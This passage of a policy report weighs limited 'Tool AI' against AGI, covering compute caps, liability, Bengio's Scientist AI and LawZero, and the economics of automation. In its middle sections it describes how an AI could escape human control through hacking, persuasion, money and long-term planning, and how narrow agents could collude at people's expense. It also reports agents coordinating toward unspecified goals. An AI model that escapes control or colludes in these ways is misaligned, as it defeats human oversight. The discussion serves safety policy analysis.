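5. Governments can stop companies from building AGI, because it takes enormous numbers of chips that only a few companies can make.

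Aguirre concludes that governments should prohibit full AGI and superintelligence, at least until someone can show how to control them. Other AI would stay legal, with more supervision where the risk is higher. An auction-bidding bot is autonomous but neither general nor very capable, so it causes little concern. AlphaGo is very capable, but only at Go. Systems that combine two of these properties (autonomy, generality and capability), such as self-driving cars, are more useful and need more care. Aguirre compares a tool to a chainsaw, which can injure people but isn't inherently unsafe in the way a pet tiger is.

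In *Engineering the future*, a later chapter, Aguirre sets two conditions for Tool AI. People must make the key decisions, and any part that acts on its own must come with a guarantee, meaning a stated probability of failure and a reason to believe it. Aguirre hopes that some of these guarantees will be mathematical proofs, such as a proof that a person can always shut the system down. AI has become very good at writing proofs since 2025, which makes the idea more plausible. But someone still has to specify exactly what the proof should establish, and "a person can shut it down" is much easier to specify than "it will not harm anyone".

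The premise that tools will be enough depends on keeping the three properties apart, which Aguirre admits in a note is hard. Pushing one very far tends to raise the others, and a highly capable, general system may be easy to make autonomous. Aguirre suggests training some systems to be bad at planning, or building "oracles" that avoid questions about what to do. Both would make the product less useful, so few companies are likely to do either without a legal incentive.

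### Aguirre's four measures

Aguirre proposes four kinds of law to supply that reason.

| Measure | Main requirement |
|---|---|
| Compute accounting | Companies report the computing used to train and run models above 10²⁵ operations in total or 10¹⁸ per second |
| Compute caps | No AI output may draw on more than 10²⁷ operations in total, or on more than 10²⁰ per second |
| Liability | Developers are strictly liable for harm from systems that are highly capable, general and autonomous |
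| Tiered regulation | Companies need licences, with conditions that get stricter as capability rises |

An operation here is a single addition or multiplication. The cap on total operations is about 50 times the 2 × 10²⁵ or so used to train GPT-4, and no model had reached it when Aguirre was writing in March 2025. Most specialised systems would fall far below it. AlphaFold, for example, used about a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's computing. Aguirre estimates that a model needs 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ operations per second to handle text as fast as a person, so a system at the speed cap could in principle run at least ten thousand such streams at once.

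Enforcement would rely on hardware in AI chips. Many phones already contain hardware that lets the owner lock them remotely, and AI chips could have similar features. To check where a chip is, a regulator would send it a message and time the signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is nearby. Other features could limit which chips can connect to one another, or require new permission for a chip to keep running after a certain number of operations. The regulator could then switch off a model by withholding permission.

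However, computing is only a rough proxy for capability, and the amount needed for a given capability can fall over time. Aguirre cites a study in which the computing needed to reach a given level of image recognition fell 2.5-fold each year. If that rate applied to general models, five years of progress would reduce the requirement about 100-fold, and developers could stay under the cap while building what would once have taken 10²⁹ operations. Regulators would have to keep lowering the cap, and as chips improved it would affect smaller and smaller companies. Aguirre accepts this and treats the caps as a backstop against runaway superintelligence. An agreement would also have to bind at least the United States and China.

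Liability could start sooner, because legislators wouldn't first need to write detailed technical standards. Developers normally pay for harm only if someone proves they were at fault. Under strict liability they would pay regardless, as companies that transport explosives do. Liability would be "joint and several", so each party responsible for the system could owe the full amount, and executives could in some cases face criminal charges. A company could escape these rules by showing that its system was weak, narrow, passive or reliably under control, which gives it a direct incentive to build tools. Liability works only for harm that a company could survive and a court could later judge, so Aguirre also wants licences. At the lowest tier a company would only notify the regulator, while at the highest it would have to provide numerical safety guarantees before starting development.

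### Limiting what a system knows or can do

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) divide agency into three parts: intelligence, which includes knowledge; affordances, the actions available to a system; and goal-directedness, a preference for some outcomes over others. They argue that an AI needs all three to escape human control, so removing one should prevent most ways of losing control.

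A specialised system's limited knowledge can leave it unable to escape human control. To escape, an AI would probably have to hack computers, persuade people to help it, obtain money and plan over a long period. A protein predictor can't do any of this. Bengio and colleagues suggest using a safe general system to produce training data for a single field, excluding subjects such as hacking and persuasion, and training a specialist on those data. The specialist could surpass every human expert and still be unable to escape by itself. They add that it might not always be the best system available, because models learn to reason by analogy from exposure to many subjects. Experiments are needed to show whether developers can build such specialists without losing much ability.

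Developers can also limit the actions a system can take. An agent that can only steer a car, or operate a robot in a drug laboratory, has few ways to cause a wider disaster. These limits are fragile if the agent knows a lot, because even a system confined to one computer can influence the people who read its answers. Internet access weakens them much further because, as Bengio and colleagues point out, the head of an organisation could now do the whole job remotely.

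Several narrow agents might still be dangerous together. If two systems can each achieve their goals more easily by cooperating at people's expense, it is rational for them to do so, even if nobody programmed them to. For example, one could break into a bank's computers while the other talked an employee into ignoring the alarm. This would be a hostile version of the patchwork hypothesis of Tomašev and colleagues. Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026) describes recent incidents in which agents coordinated towards goals that nobody had specified, which makes collusion among agents much less speculative. Collusion among specialists would require more, because each would have to know enough about the world outside its field to recognise what the other had to offer. The worry applies only to specialists that are also agents, since a protein predictor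 with no goals could not collude.

### Scientist AI

"Scientist AI", the main proposal from Bengio and colleagues, could have knowledge of every subject, including hacking and persuasion, so it would not be narrow. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues explain that the aim is to make the system intelligent while limiting the actions it can take and how far it pursues goals. Its safety would come from having no goals and being able only to answer questions, rather than from the limited knowledge that makes a specialist safe.

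The design combines a "world model", which produces theories that could explain the available evidence, with an "inference machine", which uses them to estimate the probability that an answer is true. Suppose two theories explain the evidence equally well, but one predicts that a new drug will kill 10% of patients and the other predicts no deaths. Ordinary training can lead a model to adopt either theory with full confidence. Scientist AI is supposed to average them and report a 5% risk of death. If it were checking another AI's actions and had to block any with a risk above 1%, it would stop the drug trial, even though the drug might kill no one.

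A language model learns to continue what people write, so it may learn to imitate their motives as well as their knowledge. Scientist AI would instead treat most sentences as evidence that somebody made a claim, and then estimate whether the claim was true. It could therefore predict what a liar would write without learning to lie itself.

A user could still turn Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do to achieve some goal, carrying out the answer, and reporting the result. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this and propose having a second copy of the system check each question and answer for danger. They add that laws would have to deal with people who removed the check. Scientist AI therefore addresses the risk of a system developing its own aims far better than the risk of someone giving it aims.

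### What LawZero has built

Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, in June 2025 to develop the idea. Its main published result so far is theoretical. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) argues that training is very unlikely to produce a Scientist AI with dangerous hidden aims. To cause a disaster despite a safety check, the system would have to understate the danger in a coordinated way across many questions.

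A simplified example shows why that would be rare. If a disaster required a particular wrong answer to each of 20 questions, and each had a one in ten chance of occurring by accident, the chance of all 20 would be one in 10²⁰. The calculation fails if something makes the errors occur together, as rewarding a system for the effects of its answers could. LawZero's training method therefore never gives such rewards. Bengio and colleagues prove that, under this and other conditions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. Another condition is that dangerous predictors are rare among those that training could produce, which they argue for but can't yet demonstrate.

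The proof also covers less than a finished product would need. The researchers specify what the step that separates claims from facts must achieve but give no algorithm for it. They exclude errors caused by too little data or computing, as well as deliberate misuse. LawZero adds in its summary, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), that the argument does not by itself cover larger agents built on the predictor, and proposes experiments to test the assumptions.

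LawZero had about 40 staff in July 2026 and had not decided what its eventual product would be, according to Patriquin (2026), in *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*. The immediate goal was a guardrail that companies could attach to existing models. LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from Nvidia later that month. In September the Canadian and German governments provided 300 million Canadian dollars, as BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* reports, part of it for computing infrastructure in Canada. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*

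Timing is a serious weakness of Scientist AI. 80,000 Hours (2026), which interviewed Bengio in April, notes critics' concern that it will arrive too late to matter, because leading models are improving quickly and are expensive to match. Bengio and colleagues say that a guardrail must be at least as capable as the AI it checks, so LawZero has to keep up with the companies building leading models or persuade them to adopt its methods.

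### Tools for good, or tools for now

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, would draw the line in a similar place to Aguirre. In a talk in Seoul reported by Viet Nam News (2026), he said that a narrow system usually fails within its own task, while a general agent can fail in so many ways that developers can't foresee them. He dismissed many current safeguards as filters that block bad outputs after a model has started producing them. He thinks that narrow tools that don't harm others should have as little regulation as possible, and that nobody should build superintelligence until someone knows how to control it. Since he believes nobody ever will, this condition would in practice be a ban.

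Yampolskiy would also make developers prove that their products meet safety guarantees "under all circumstances", and compares this with the rules for cars, aircraft and medicines. Those rules are less strict, since regulators approve medicines they know will harm some patients, if the benefits are large enough. Aguirre's demand for a credible failure rate is closer to normal practice, although nobody can yet calculate one for a general agent.

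Others see tools mainly as a way to gain time. The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes emerging technologies, published a scenario in which society gets many of the expected benefits of AGI from powerful systems with limited agency. Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers, who wrote it, interviewed and took comments from researchers and technologists, including Aguirre and people at Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Nearly all the experts they interviewed preferred a Tool AI future, at least for the near term. Under the launch post, a reader pointed out that only one of 39 people in a survey on the same forum had voted to ban AI agents. A member of the project team replied that the experts had mostly seen tools as an interim solution and might have reacted differently to a permanent one. Neither group was representative, but the exchange suggests that many people who would reject a permanent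 limit could support a temporary one.

### Dangerous specialists

A narrow system can be very dangerous if it specialises in something dangerous. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment with a program that designs drug molecules and normally avoids those it predicts will be toxic. When the researchers made it favour toxicity instead, it proposed 40,000 molecules in under six hours, including the nerve agent VX and others it predicted would be deadlier. The program had no goals of its own and no general knowledge. A program that only finds flaws in software could be just as useful to a criminal.

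The experiment produced only designs, and making a nerve agent also takes skill and materials. A general agent could be more dangerous because it might guide a beginner through the remaining steps. Narrowness therefore limits who can misuse a system but does not make misuse impossible. Aguirre concedes in a note that an expert virology system should probably face stricter rules even if it is narrow and passive. Bengio and colleagues similarly advise excluding hacking and persuasion from a specialist's training. Yampolskiy's light regulation would suit a protein predictor, but a regulator deciding which systems to leave alone would need to consider their subject as well as whether they are narrow.

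### Who gets to decide

Limits on AI also give power to whoever sets them. A government could use the hardware meant for stopping dangerous models to stop a rival's harmless one. Aguirre acknowledges that the scheme resembles nationalising computing, since the state would control much of how people used it, but answers that the monitoring could cover only a few large companies and record how much computing they used without revealing their data. Aguirre also considers the scheme much safer than a merger between governments and the major AI companies, which would nationalise the most powerful AI.

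That answer depends on the government. A democracy with independent courts might use such controls sparingly, but the chips would work equally well for a government without independent courts. Releasing models for anyone to download would spread power more widely, but users could then remove the safeguards. Aguirre would instead have public or non-profit organisations build AI, require AI assistants to put their users' interests first, and let governments hold shares in AI companies and pay dividends to the public. These policies would be more reliable at spreading the income from AI than at restraining a government that controlled the chips.

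### The price of waiting

Aguirre accepts that curing all diseases will take longer without AGI, and calls this "a real cost". He argues that biologists with good tools will make rapid progress anyway, and that a later, safer AGI would still benefit almost everyone. But about 60 million people die each year, and a later cure won't help those who die before it arrives.

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to spread concern about the subject, turned this objection into a calculation in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal. Suppose people alive today have 40 years left on average. Suppose too that superintelligence would reduce everyone's risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them an average of about 1,400 years. If p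 is the probability that it kills everyone at once, then building it increases life expectancy when

(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any p below about 97%.

Even so, developers shouldn't necessarily go as fast as possible, because waiting may lower the risk. Roughly 0.75% of people currently die each year. With a 20% risk of catastrophe, a one-year delay would save more lives than it lost, on average, if it reduced the risk to below about 19.4%. Bostrom's fuller models include safety progress, the quality of life before and after, and the possibility that people value extra centuries of life less than extra years. Under many settings, the best policy in these models is to move quickly until the system exists and then pause briefly before full deployment, when researchers can study the actual system. Bostrom also warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good.

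The calculation counts only people who are already alive. It also assumes that superintelligence could nearly abolish death from ageing and disease, but nobody knows whether it could. Anyone who also cares about future generations has far more to lose from extinction, and would accept much less risk to avoid waiting a few decades.

An even more important assumption behind the 97% figure is that without superintelligence, people will go on dying at about today's rate. If scientists with AI tools could produce the same medicine 20 years later than superintelligence would, roughly a sixth of the people now alive would die in the meantime and the rest would benefit. Superintelligence would then be worth building immediately only if it added less than about a 16% risk of killing everyone. So Bostrom's case against a long-term limit depends heavily on whether Aguirre is right about what tools can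 do.

A world that refused to build superintelligence might also have weaker defences against other disasters, such as pandemics and nuclear war. Bengio and colleagues doubt that superintelligence would protect people reliably. If a hostile AI released an engineered virus, a friendly one might design a vaccine quickly, but clinical trials and manufacturing could still take months. Societies can improve testing and manufacturing without superintelligence.

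### Resilience instead of caps

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject the choice between racing to superintelligence and capping AI. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society profoundly but over decades, as organisations learned to use them. They distinguish a system's capability from its power to change its surroundings, and argue that people can limit that power without limiting capability. Companies and regulators already limit the power of other technology with audits, monitoring and automatic cut-offs.

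They also argued that the best place to stop misuse is often outside the model. A request to a model for a persuasive email doesn't show whether the user is a marketer or a fraudster, but an email provider can detect and block a fraudulent campaign. They thought restricting powerful AI to a few approved companies would make society more fragile, because everyone would depend on those companies and a single leak could defeat the policy. They preferred resilience, meaning that many institutions prepare to withstand harm and recover from it.

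AI has advanced quickly since then. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan call it transformative and expect capabilities to keep improving fast. They take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research, without assuming that this leads to superintelligence. They still think that human and organisational change will determine how quickly AI has its effects, partly because they see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks. They want institutions to reform, and describe resilience as the most neglected defence.

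Aguirre agrees with much of this about tools. *Engineering the future* concludes that decent institutions can probably manage tools about as powerful as the best systems of 2025. The disagreement is about much more powerful systems and how easily capability turns into power. If an AI needs years of cooperation from companies and officials before it can affect much, institutions have time to notice and correct problems. Bengio and colleagues expect a highly capable agent to get that cooperation by persuasion, or to do without it by hacking. Resilience would then have to work against an opponent that could adapt to each new defence, and it can't help after a disaster nobody recovers from. A cap could prevent such a disaster, but only if governments set it low enough before they knew exactly where the danger began.

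## Economic theory of what companies choose to build

How hard governments would have to push to keep AI limited depends on what companies would build if left alone. Companies build what they expect to sell, and a system that replaces a worker can often sell for more than one that assists. Suppose an employee costs a firm $60,000 a year and produces work worth about the same. A tool that makes the employee 10% more productive is worth about $6,000 a year to the firm, while a system that does the whole job is worth up to $60,000. Competition between developers would push both prices down towards the cost of running the software, but the most a developer could charge is much higher for the replacement.

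A general system also has more potential customers. *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) reports that the US had 161,000 aircraft mechanics in 2024, with median pay of $79,000. A specialised system that replaced them all would save employers roughly $13 billion a year in wages. A general system could compete for that money and for the wages of accountants, programmers and everyone else, while its developer would pay for the shared training only once.

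Tools have the advantage when they let people do something valuable that nobody could do before, because the gain can then exceed a worker's wage. Economists disagree about how common such tools would be and whether the market would supply enough of them.

### When a firm automates a task

*Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) treats production as a collection of tasks. Making a shirt involves design, spinning, weaving, dyeing, accounting and sales, and either people or machines (including software) can do each one. A firm automates a task when a machine can do it at a lower cost per unit of output than a worker. If a clerk costs $30 an hour and processes ten invoices an hour, each invoice costs $3, and a program that processes one for $2 will replace the clerk.

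The model arranges tasks along a line from N − 1 to N, with those that suit people best at the top. Machines do the tasks up to a point I, and people do the rest. In the simplest version, the share of income that goes to workers is

labour share = N − I

and their total pay is output multiplied by that share. Automation moves I up, which takes tasks away from people (the displacement effect). It also makes production cheaper, so output grows, and with it the demand for people in the remaining tasks (the productivity effect). Inventions that create new work for people move N up (the reinstatement effect).

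The table shows how these effects combine in an invented economy.

| Change | Output | Labour share | Total pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 60% | 60 |
| Automation with a small productivity gain | 103 | 55% | 56.7 |
| Automation with a large productivity gain | 112 | 55% | 61.6 |
| Automation with a small gain, plus new tasks | 105 | 60% | 63 |

If automation cuts the labour share from 60% to 55%, output must grow by more than 9% for workers' total pay to rise. A machine that is only slightly cheaper than the people it replaces is therefore worse for workers than a much more productive one, because it takes over just as many tasks but adds little output.

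New tasks have been a major source of jobs in the past. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute about half of US employment growth between 1980 and 2015 to occupations whose job titles or tasks changed. They estimate that displacement sped up over the three decades before 2019 while the creation of new tasks slowed, which helps explain why total pay grew so slowly.

New tasks protect workers only if people can do them better or more cheaply than machines. A specialised machine can't do a new task until someone redesigns it, so the task goes to people by default. A general system might learn new tasks as soon as they appeared. Automation (I) would then rise along with the creation of new tasks (N), and the labour share wouldn't recover. People could still find work, but their pay couldn't exceed the cost of having the machine do it. The history of job creation is therefore weaker evidence about general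 AI than about specialised machines such as looms or tractors.

### How taxes can tip the choice

Taxes can lead a firm to choose a machine that uses more resources than the worker it replaces. Suppose a worker costs 100 plus 25% tax, so the firm pays 125. A machine that does the same work costs 115 plus 5% tax, so the firm pays 120.75 and automates. The firm saves 4.25, but the government collects 19.25 less in tax. The economy wastes the difference, 15, provided the worker's time is worth 100 elsewhere. If the worker would struggle to find another job, the waste is larger.

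*Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo, 2020) estimates actual tax rates and compares them with the rates that are optimal in its model.

| | Labour | Equipment and software |
|---|---|---|
| About 2000 | About 25% | About 20% |
| 2010s | 25.5% | 10% |
| After the 2017 tax reform | About 25.5% | About 5% |
| Recommended by the model | 18.2% | 26.7% |

These rates are more complex than the surcharges in the example. The labour rate is a share of everything an employer spends on a worker, and it combines income tax, payroll tax and an allowance for benefits that workers value at less than they cost. The machine rate applies to the return left after wear and tear.

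About half of the fall in the machine rate before 2017 came from more generous depreciation rules. A company normally deducts the cost of equipment from its taxable profit over several years. "Bonus depreciation" lets it deduct more of the cost immediately, which is worth more because the tax saving comes sooner. The 2017 law let companies deduct the full cost immediately until the end of 2022. The share they could deduct immediately fell to 80% in 2023, 60% in 2024 and 40% at the start of 2025. In July 2025 Congress permanently restored the full deduction for equipment acquired after 19 January 2025. The 5% estimate, which assumes a full deduction, is therefore a better guide to current law than the 10% estimate.

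Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo calculate that moving from the tax rates of the 2010s to the recommended ones would raise employment by about 4%. Welfare would rise by much less, the equivalent of 0.38% more consumption, because machines are only slightly better or worse than people at the tasks that would switch back to people. If a government couldn't change the rates, a tax of about 10% on automating such borderline tasks would raise employment by 1.1% and reduce output by 0.1%.

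The recommended tax rates depend on how strongly people respond to taxes. If people saved much less when the government taxed the returns, a high tax on capital would leave workers with fewer machines and lower wages. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo assume that savers and workers respond about equally, and find that the tax system favours machines even if savers respond somewhat more than workers. Many theoretical models assume a far stronger response from savers, and in those models the best long-run tax on capital can be zero.

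*Does the Tax Code Favor Robots?* makes the more basic objection that "bias" depends on the baseline. The US system favours capital compared with an income tax, which treats wages and investment returns alike, but penalises it compared with a consumption tax, which exempts the return on saving. The essay also points out that building robots takes the labour of engineers, whose pay is often taxed more heavily than that of the workers the robots might displace. This applies to AI too, because researchers' salaries are part of its cost, although so are chips and electricity. The engineers' taxes narrow the gap in the worked example but close it only if labour makes up most of the machine's cost.

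### The Turing Trap

Firms might automate too much even under neutral taxes. Alan Turing proposed testing whether a machine can imitate a person so well that nobody can tell them apart. In *The Turing Trap*, Brynjolfsson (2022) accepts that human-like AI could bring much higher productivity and more leisure, but warns against making imitation the main goal. As machines become better substitutes for workers, workers lose bargaining power and come to depend on whoever controls the machines. The trap is that they also lose political power, so they may be unable to gain a share of the wealth by voting or negotiating. Workers whom AI makes more productive are still needed, so they can insist on being paid.

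Brynjolfsson also argues that augmentation creates far more value in the long run because it leads to new products and abilities. A machine that did every job of the year 1800 would make plenty of candles but would not invent electric light. This is a good argument against copying existing work, but less persuasive against superintelligence, which might invent electric light itself. The argument about bargaining power, by contrast, gets stronger as AI becomes more capable.

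Employers can gain from depending less on their staff, even when society loses. Suppose a worker earns 120 but could earn only 100 elsewhere, perhaps because the firm has a hit product and needs that worker's knowledge. A machine costing 110 would save the firm 10 but waste 10 of society's resources. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson cite evidence that firms target automation at tasks where workers earn this kind of premium. Part of the demand for AI therefore comes from employers' incentive to weaken workers.

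### Four choices and a different kind of AI

Daron Acemoglu, in Prospect's *AI’s biggest secret* (2025), describes the direction of AI as four linked choices:

1. AGI, or tools that serve people.
2. Automating existing tasks, or giving workers new abilities.
3. Very large all-purpose models, or models for a single domain.
4. International conflict, or partial cooperation.

Acemoglu argues that the industry has chosen the first option each time, partly because its companies know how to make money from automation and advertising, and partly because many of their leaders believe machines should surpass people. These choices reinforce one another. A company that expects AGI soon has little reason to build tools for workers it expects to replace, and a country has little reason to cooperate if it expects the winner to dominate.

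However, the link between how specialised a model is and whether it replaces workers is looser than Acemoglu suggests. A domain-specific model can replace workers, as a self-driving taxi does, and an all-purpose model can assist them. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson acknowledge this in their 2026 paper. They define "pro-worker AI" as AI that makes human skills more valuable by expanding what workers can do, and they treat it as a way of using technology that needs no distinct kind of model.

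Their main example is three imaginary tools for aircraft mechanics. The "Automator" shows an untrained person which screw to turn, so airlines no longer need to pay for expertise. The "Assistant" suggests tests and repairs to a qualified mechanic, who can then take on harder problems. "Liftoff" teaches mechanics to maintain spacecraft, a new field where trained people are scarce. A developer could probably build all three on the same general-purpose model, but they would affect mechanics' pay very differently.

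Even the Assistant might hurt some workers, because it lets beginners compete with experienced mechanics. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson therefore consider technologies unambiguously good for workers only if they create new tasks. They are less sure about a search tool that helps US patent examiners find earlier inventions. The tool would make examiners' expertise more valuable if they used the time saved to study applications more deeply, but it might only save labour if they did the same work faster.

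The economist Joshua Gans complains in *wtf is pro worker ai* that the paper never makes clear what "pro-worker AI" means. AEI's *The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026) repeats the criticism and adds that millions of business decisions, which no government can plan, determine how a technology affects jobs. The patent example supports them. If economists can't classify a tool that examiners already use, officials will struggle to classify one that doesn't exist yet. That makes it risky to subsidise particular products, but it doesn't justify a tax system that favours machines over workers in general.

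Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson also give a technical reason to expect collaboration between AI and people to succeed. A system that works alone must be nearly flawless, while one that advises an expert can be useful despite frequent mistakes, because the expert can ignore them. This advantage shrinks as AI becomes more reliable. When they wrote in February 2026, they considered AGI distant, and their practical argument for favouring tools depends on that forecast much more than their argument about wages does.

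### The case for broad automation

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett make the opposing case in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), a response to AI company leaders who expected the greatest benefits to come from scientific research. Between 1988 and 2022, US labour productivity grew by about 1.9% a year. Erdil and Barnett estimate that private and public research and development contributed about 0.4 percentage points of this, roughly a fifth. Investment in more equipment and buildings accounted for about half, and better management and learning on the job for much of the rest.

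Some researchers conclude that AI will create more value by doing ordinary work than by doing research. The United States spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on labour for research. A 1% increase in labour raises output by around 0.6%, which they estimate is about five times the effect of a 1% increase in research. Even if research drove all improvements in efficiency, labour's effect would still be twice as large. Companies also have less reason to sell AI for research, because most of the benefits of a discovery go to people outside the company that made it.

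Erdil and Barnett add that even research needs broad abilities. They listed 14 tasks that medical scientists do and judged that only six, such as writing articles and grant applications, require nothing beyond abstract reasoning. The others include handling toxic materials and preparing tissue samples. An AI that could do a scientist's whole job could therefore do most other jobs too, so they expected automation to spread through much of the workforce before research was fully automated. Progress since then has been more uneven. AI already does a growing share of the research at leading AI companies, where experiments run on computers, but its performance in ordinary office work remains patchy.

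Their figures compare broad automation with automation of research, without specifying whether one general system or thousands of specialised ones would do the work. Concluding that a general system is worth far more also requires assuming that it can do many jobs more cheaply than separate systems can. That is more plausible for office work than for physical work, where each job may need its own machine. Metacast's *AGI is Still 30 Years Away* reports that Erdil has since co-founded Mechanize, a start-up dedicated to automating all work, which gives him a financial interest in the conclusion.

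Another difference is that Erdil and Barnett measure how much automation adds to output, while Brynjolfsson worries about who gets the gain. Automating a job may add enormously to output and still transfer most of the gain from the worker to the owner of the machine. Both sides could therefore be right, in which case companies would have a strong incentive to build general systems and workers would have a strong reason to object.

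### Makers of general models and the firms that adapt them

Many specialised products start with another company's general model. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a game between a "generalist", who owns the model, and a "specialist", who adapts it to one field. They bargain over how to divide the revenue. The generalist then decides how open to make the model, on a scale from 0 (unreleased) to 1 (everything public, with no limits on use), and the specialist decides how much to improve it.

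With openness ω, the specialist improves the model's performance by

ω[1 − δ(1 − ω) − cω] / 2

where δ is the generalist's bargained share of revenue and c is the cost of running the model. If δ is 0.5 and c is 0.01, the improvement is about 0.003 when the model is almost closed (ω = 0.01), 0.19 when it is half open, and 0.50 when it is fully open. Openness helps the specialist because it makes the model cheaper to adapt and leaves the generalist less able to charge for it. The generalist gives up revenue in return for a better reputation and lower running costs. Owners of strong models therefore tend to keep them closed, while owners of weak ones may need the specialist's help to sell anything.

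Qiu and colleagues then add a regulator, who sets a minimum level of openness and a penalty for missing it. The penalty could be the cost of complying with rules from which open models are exempt. If it is smaller than what the generalist would lose by opening the model, the generalist pays it and changes nothing, so the rule costs money without helping anyone. If both the penalty and the required openness are very high, the generalist may withdraw the model. Between these extremes, the rule can make both companies better off if the model is weak, because the specialist's improvements increase the revenue they share. If the model is strong, the rule moves income from the generalist to the specialist and encourages more specialised development.

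Regulators who want more specialised products might therefore do better to regulate access to general models than to subsidise separate ones. But the calculation includes only two companies and leaves out the safety risks of open models. Some specialists would also use their access to replace workers.

### What each policy could change

Taxes are the most direct way to change whether a company chooses a worker or a machine. Governments could reduce payroll taxes, or make companies spread their deductions for equipment over more years, without deciding which AI products are good for workers. A special automation tax would require that judgement. An accounting firm might use one AI subscription to replace a clerk and help an auditor, and the tax office would have to tell the two uses apart. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo show that the distinction matters because a tax on all machines also discourages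 better equipment for tasks that machines should be doing. The digital advertising tax that Acemoglu proposes in Prospect would miss automation, because it exempts the subscriptions and software sales through which companies sell it. None of these tax changes would favour specialised AI over general AI, because a welding robot and a general agent can both replace people.

Public purchasing can be more selective, because the buyer chooses the product. According to Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, public money pays for 43% of health spending and 92% of school spending in the US. After a 2009 law offered hospitals incentives to adopt electronic records, the share that had them rose from about 10% to nearly 100% in less than a decade. Health programmes could also pay for care that nurses provide with AI support, which would create demand for a tool that developers might otherwise neglect. But these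 agencies are under pressure to cut costs, and staff are their largest expense. Public purchasing would help workers only if contracts rewarded better care or teaching as well as savings.

Public research funding is most useful for knowledge that no single company can profit from. One example is how to design AI so that people notice its mistakes and keep learning, which matters to every employer. The US government spent close to $3 billion a year on AI research between 2022 and 2024, enough to support a lot of this work but far too little to compete with private companies in building leading models. Prizes for systems that meet a public goal would let several approaches compete, although many publicly funded entrants would fail and politicians might not tolerate those failures.

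Liability adds expected harm to the price a firm compares. Suppose an AI system costs 95 and causes 10 of harm on average, while a worker costs 100 and causes 2. A firm that doesn't pay for harm chooses the AI, but one that pays for all of it chooses the worker, at 102 against 105. Aguirre's strict-liability proposal would make narrower or supervised systems relatively cheaper in the same way. The proposal could backfire if the law treated human mistakes more leniently. If the worker caused 15 of harm and the firm didn't have to pay for it, the firm would choose the worker even though the AI was safer and, once harm is counted, cheaper. Developers might also keep a person in the process mainly to take the blame.

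Competition policy has the least certain effect. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson argue that start-ups now build what the dominant companies want to buy, so blocking some acquisitions would leave room for different business models. But more competition would also make automation cheaper, and firms would then automate more tasks. Brynjolfsson fears, among other things, that a few developers will keep most of the gains. More competition would do more to prevent that than to change what employers want from AI.

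## Experiments on building capable narrow models

Liability rules can make narrow AI more attractive to companies, but only if companies know how to build narrow models that work well. A developer could train a model on data about one subject, cut a general model down to one skill, or train a general model on data that omits dangerous subjects. Researchers have tried all three, mostly on models far smaller than the leading ones.

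*On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) reports experiments on whether developers include knowledge unrelated to a model's task for convenience or because they have to. The AI models that are best at programming, for example, also contain knowledge of Roman history and cooking recipes. This extra knowledge makes a model more expensive to run and, as advocates of Tool AI argue, possibly more dangerous.

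### A skill that networks could not learn alone

The main experiment uses an artificial task built from parity problems. The parity of a string of 0s and 1s is 1 if the string has an odd number of 1s, and 0 if it has an even number. For the string 1011, one simple problem is to find the parity of the first two digits (10, so the answer is 1), and another is to find the parity of the last two (11, so 0). The composite problem is to find the parity of all four digits. A network that can already solve both simple problems only has to take the parity of its two answers, 1 and 0, which gives 1.

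In the real experiment the strings had 64 digits. Each of four simple problems depended on four of them, and the composite problem depended on all 16 of those digits. A few extra digits indicated which problem to solve, but the network had to discover from examples which positions mattered. Michaud and colleagues trained 40 networks on an equal mixture of the five problems, and 27 learned the composite one, usually within 200 million examples. They trained another 40 on the composite problem alone. None of these had learned it after 2 billion examples, even though it made up only a fifth of the mixture.

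Parity is hard to learn because a network that has found 15 of the 16 relevant digits still does no better than guessing, since the missing digit is as likely to reverse the answer as not. There are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 positions out of 64, but only about 635,000 ways to choose four. Networks can therefore learn the simple problems, and then have only four answers left to combine. Networks with two hidden layers, which can do these steps in sequence, learned much faster than networks with one. But 19 of 40 single-layer networks also learned the composite problem from the mixture, so the simple problems must help in some other way too.

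Real skills may depend on one another in a similar way. A model that checks company accounts needs arithmetic and reading, and might never learn them from accounts alone. The earlier cost example assumed that a specialist could learn the basics from data in its own field, at a cost of 90, but in the parity experiment, networks trained only on the narrow data didn't learn the skill within a very large budget.

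However, the networks needed only a little breadth. Every simple problem in the mixture was a component of the composite one. A developer who knew all the components of a skill could train a model on those alone. Nobody knows all the components of programming or medicine, so training on an enormous collection of text is probably the easiest way to make sure they are included.

### Skills that share the same neurons

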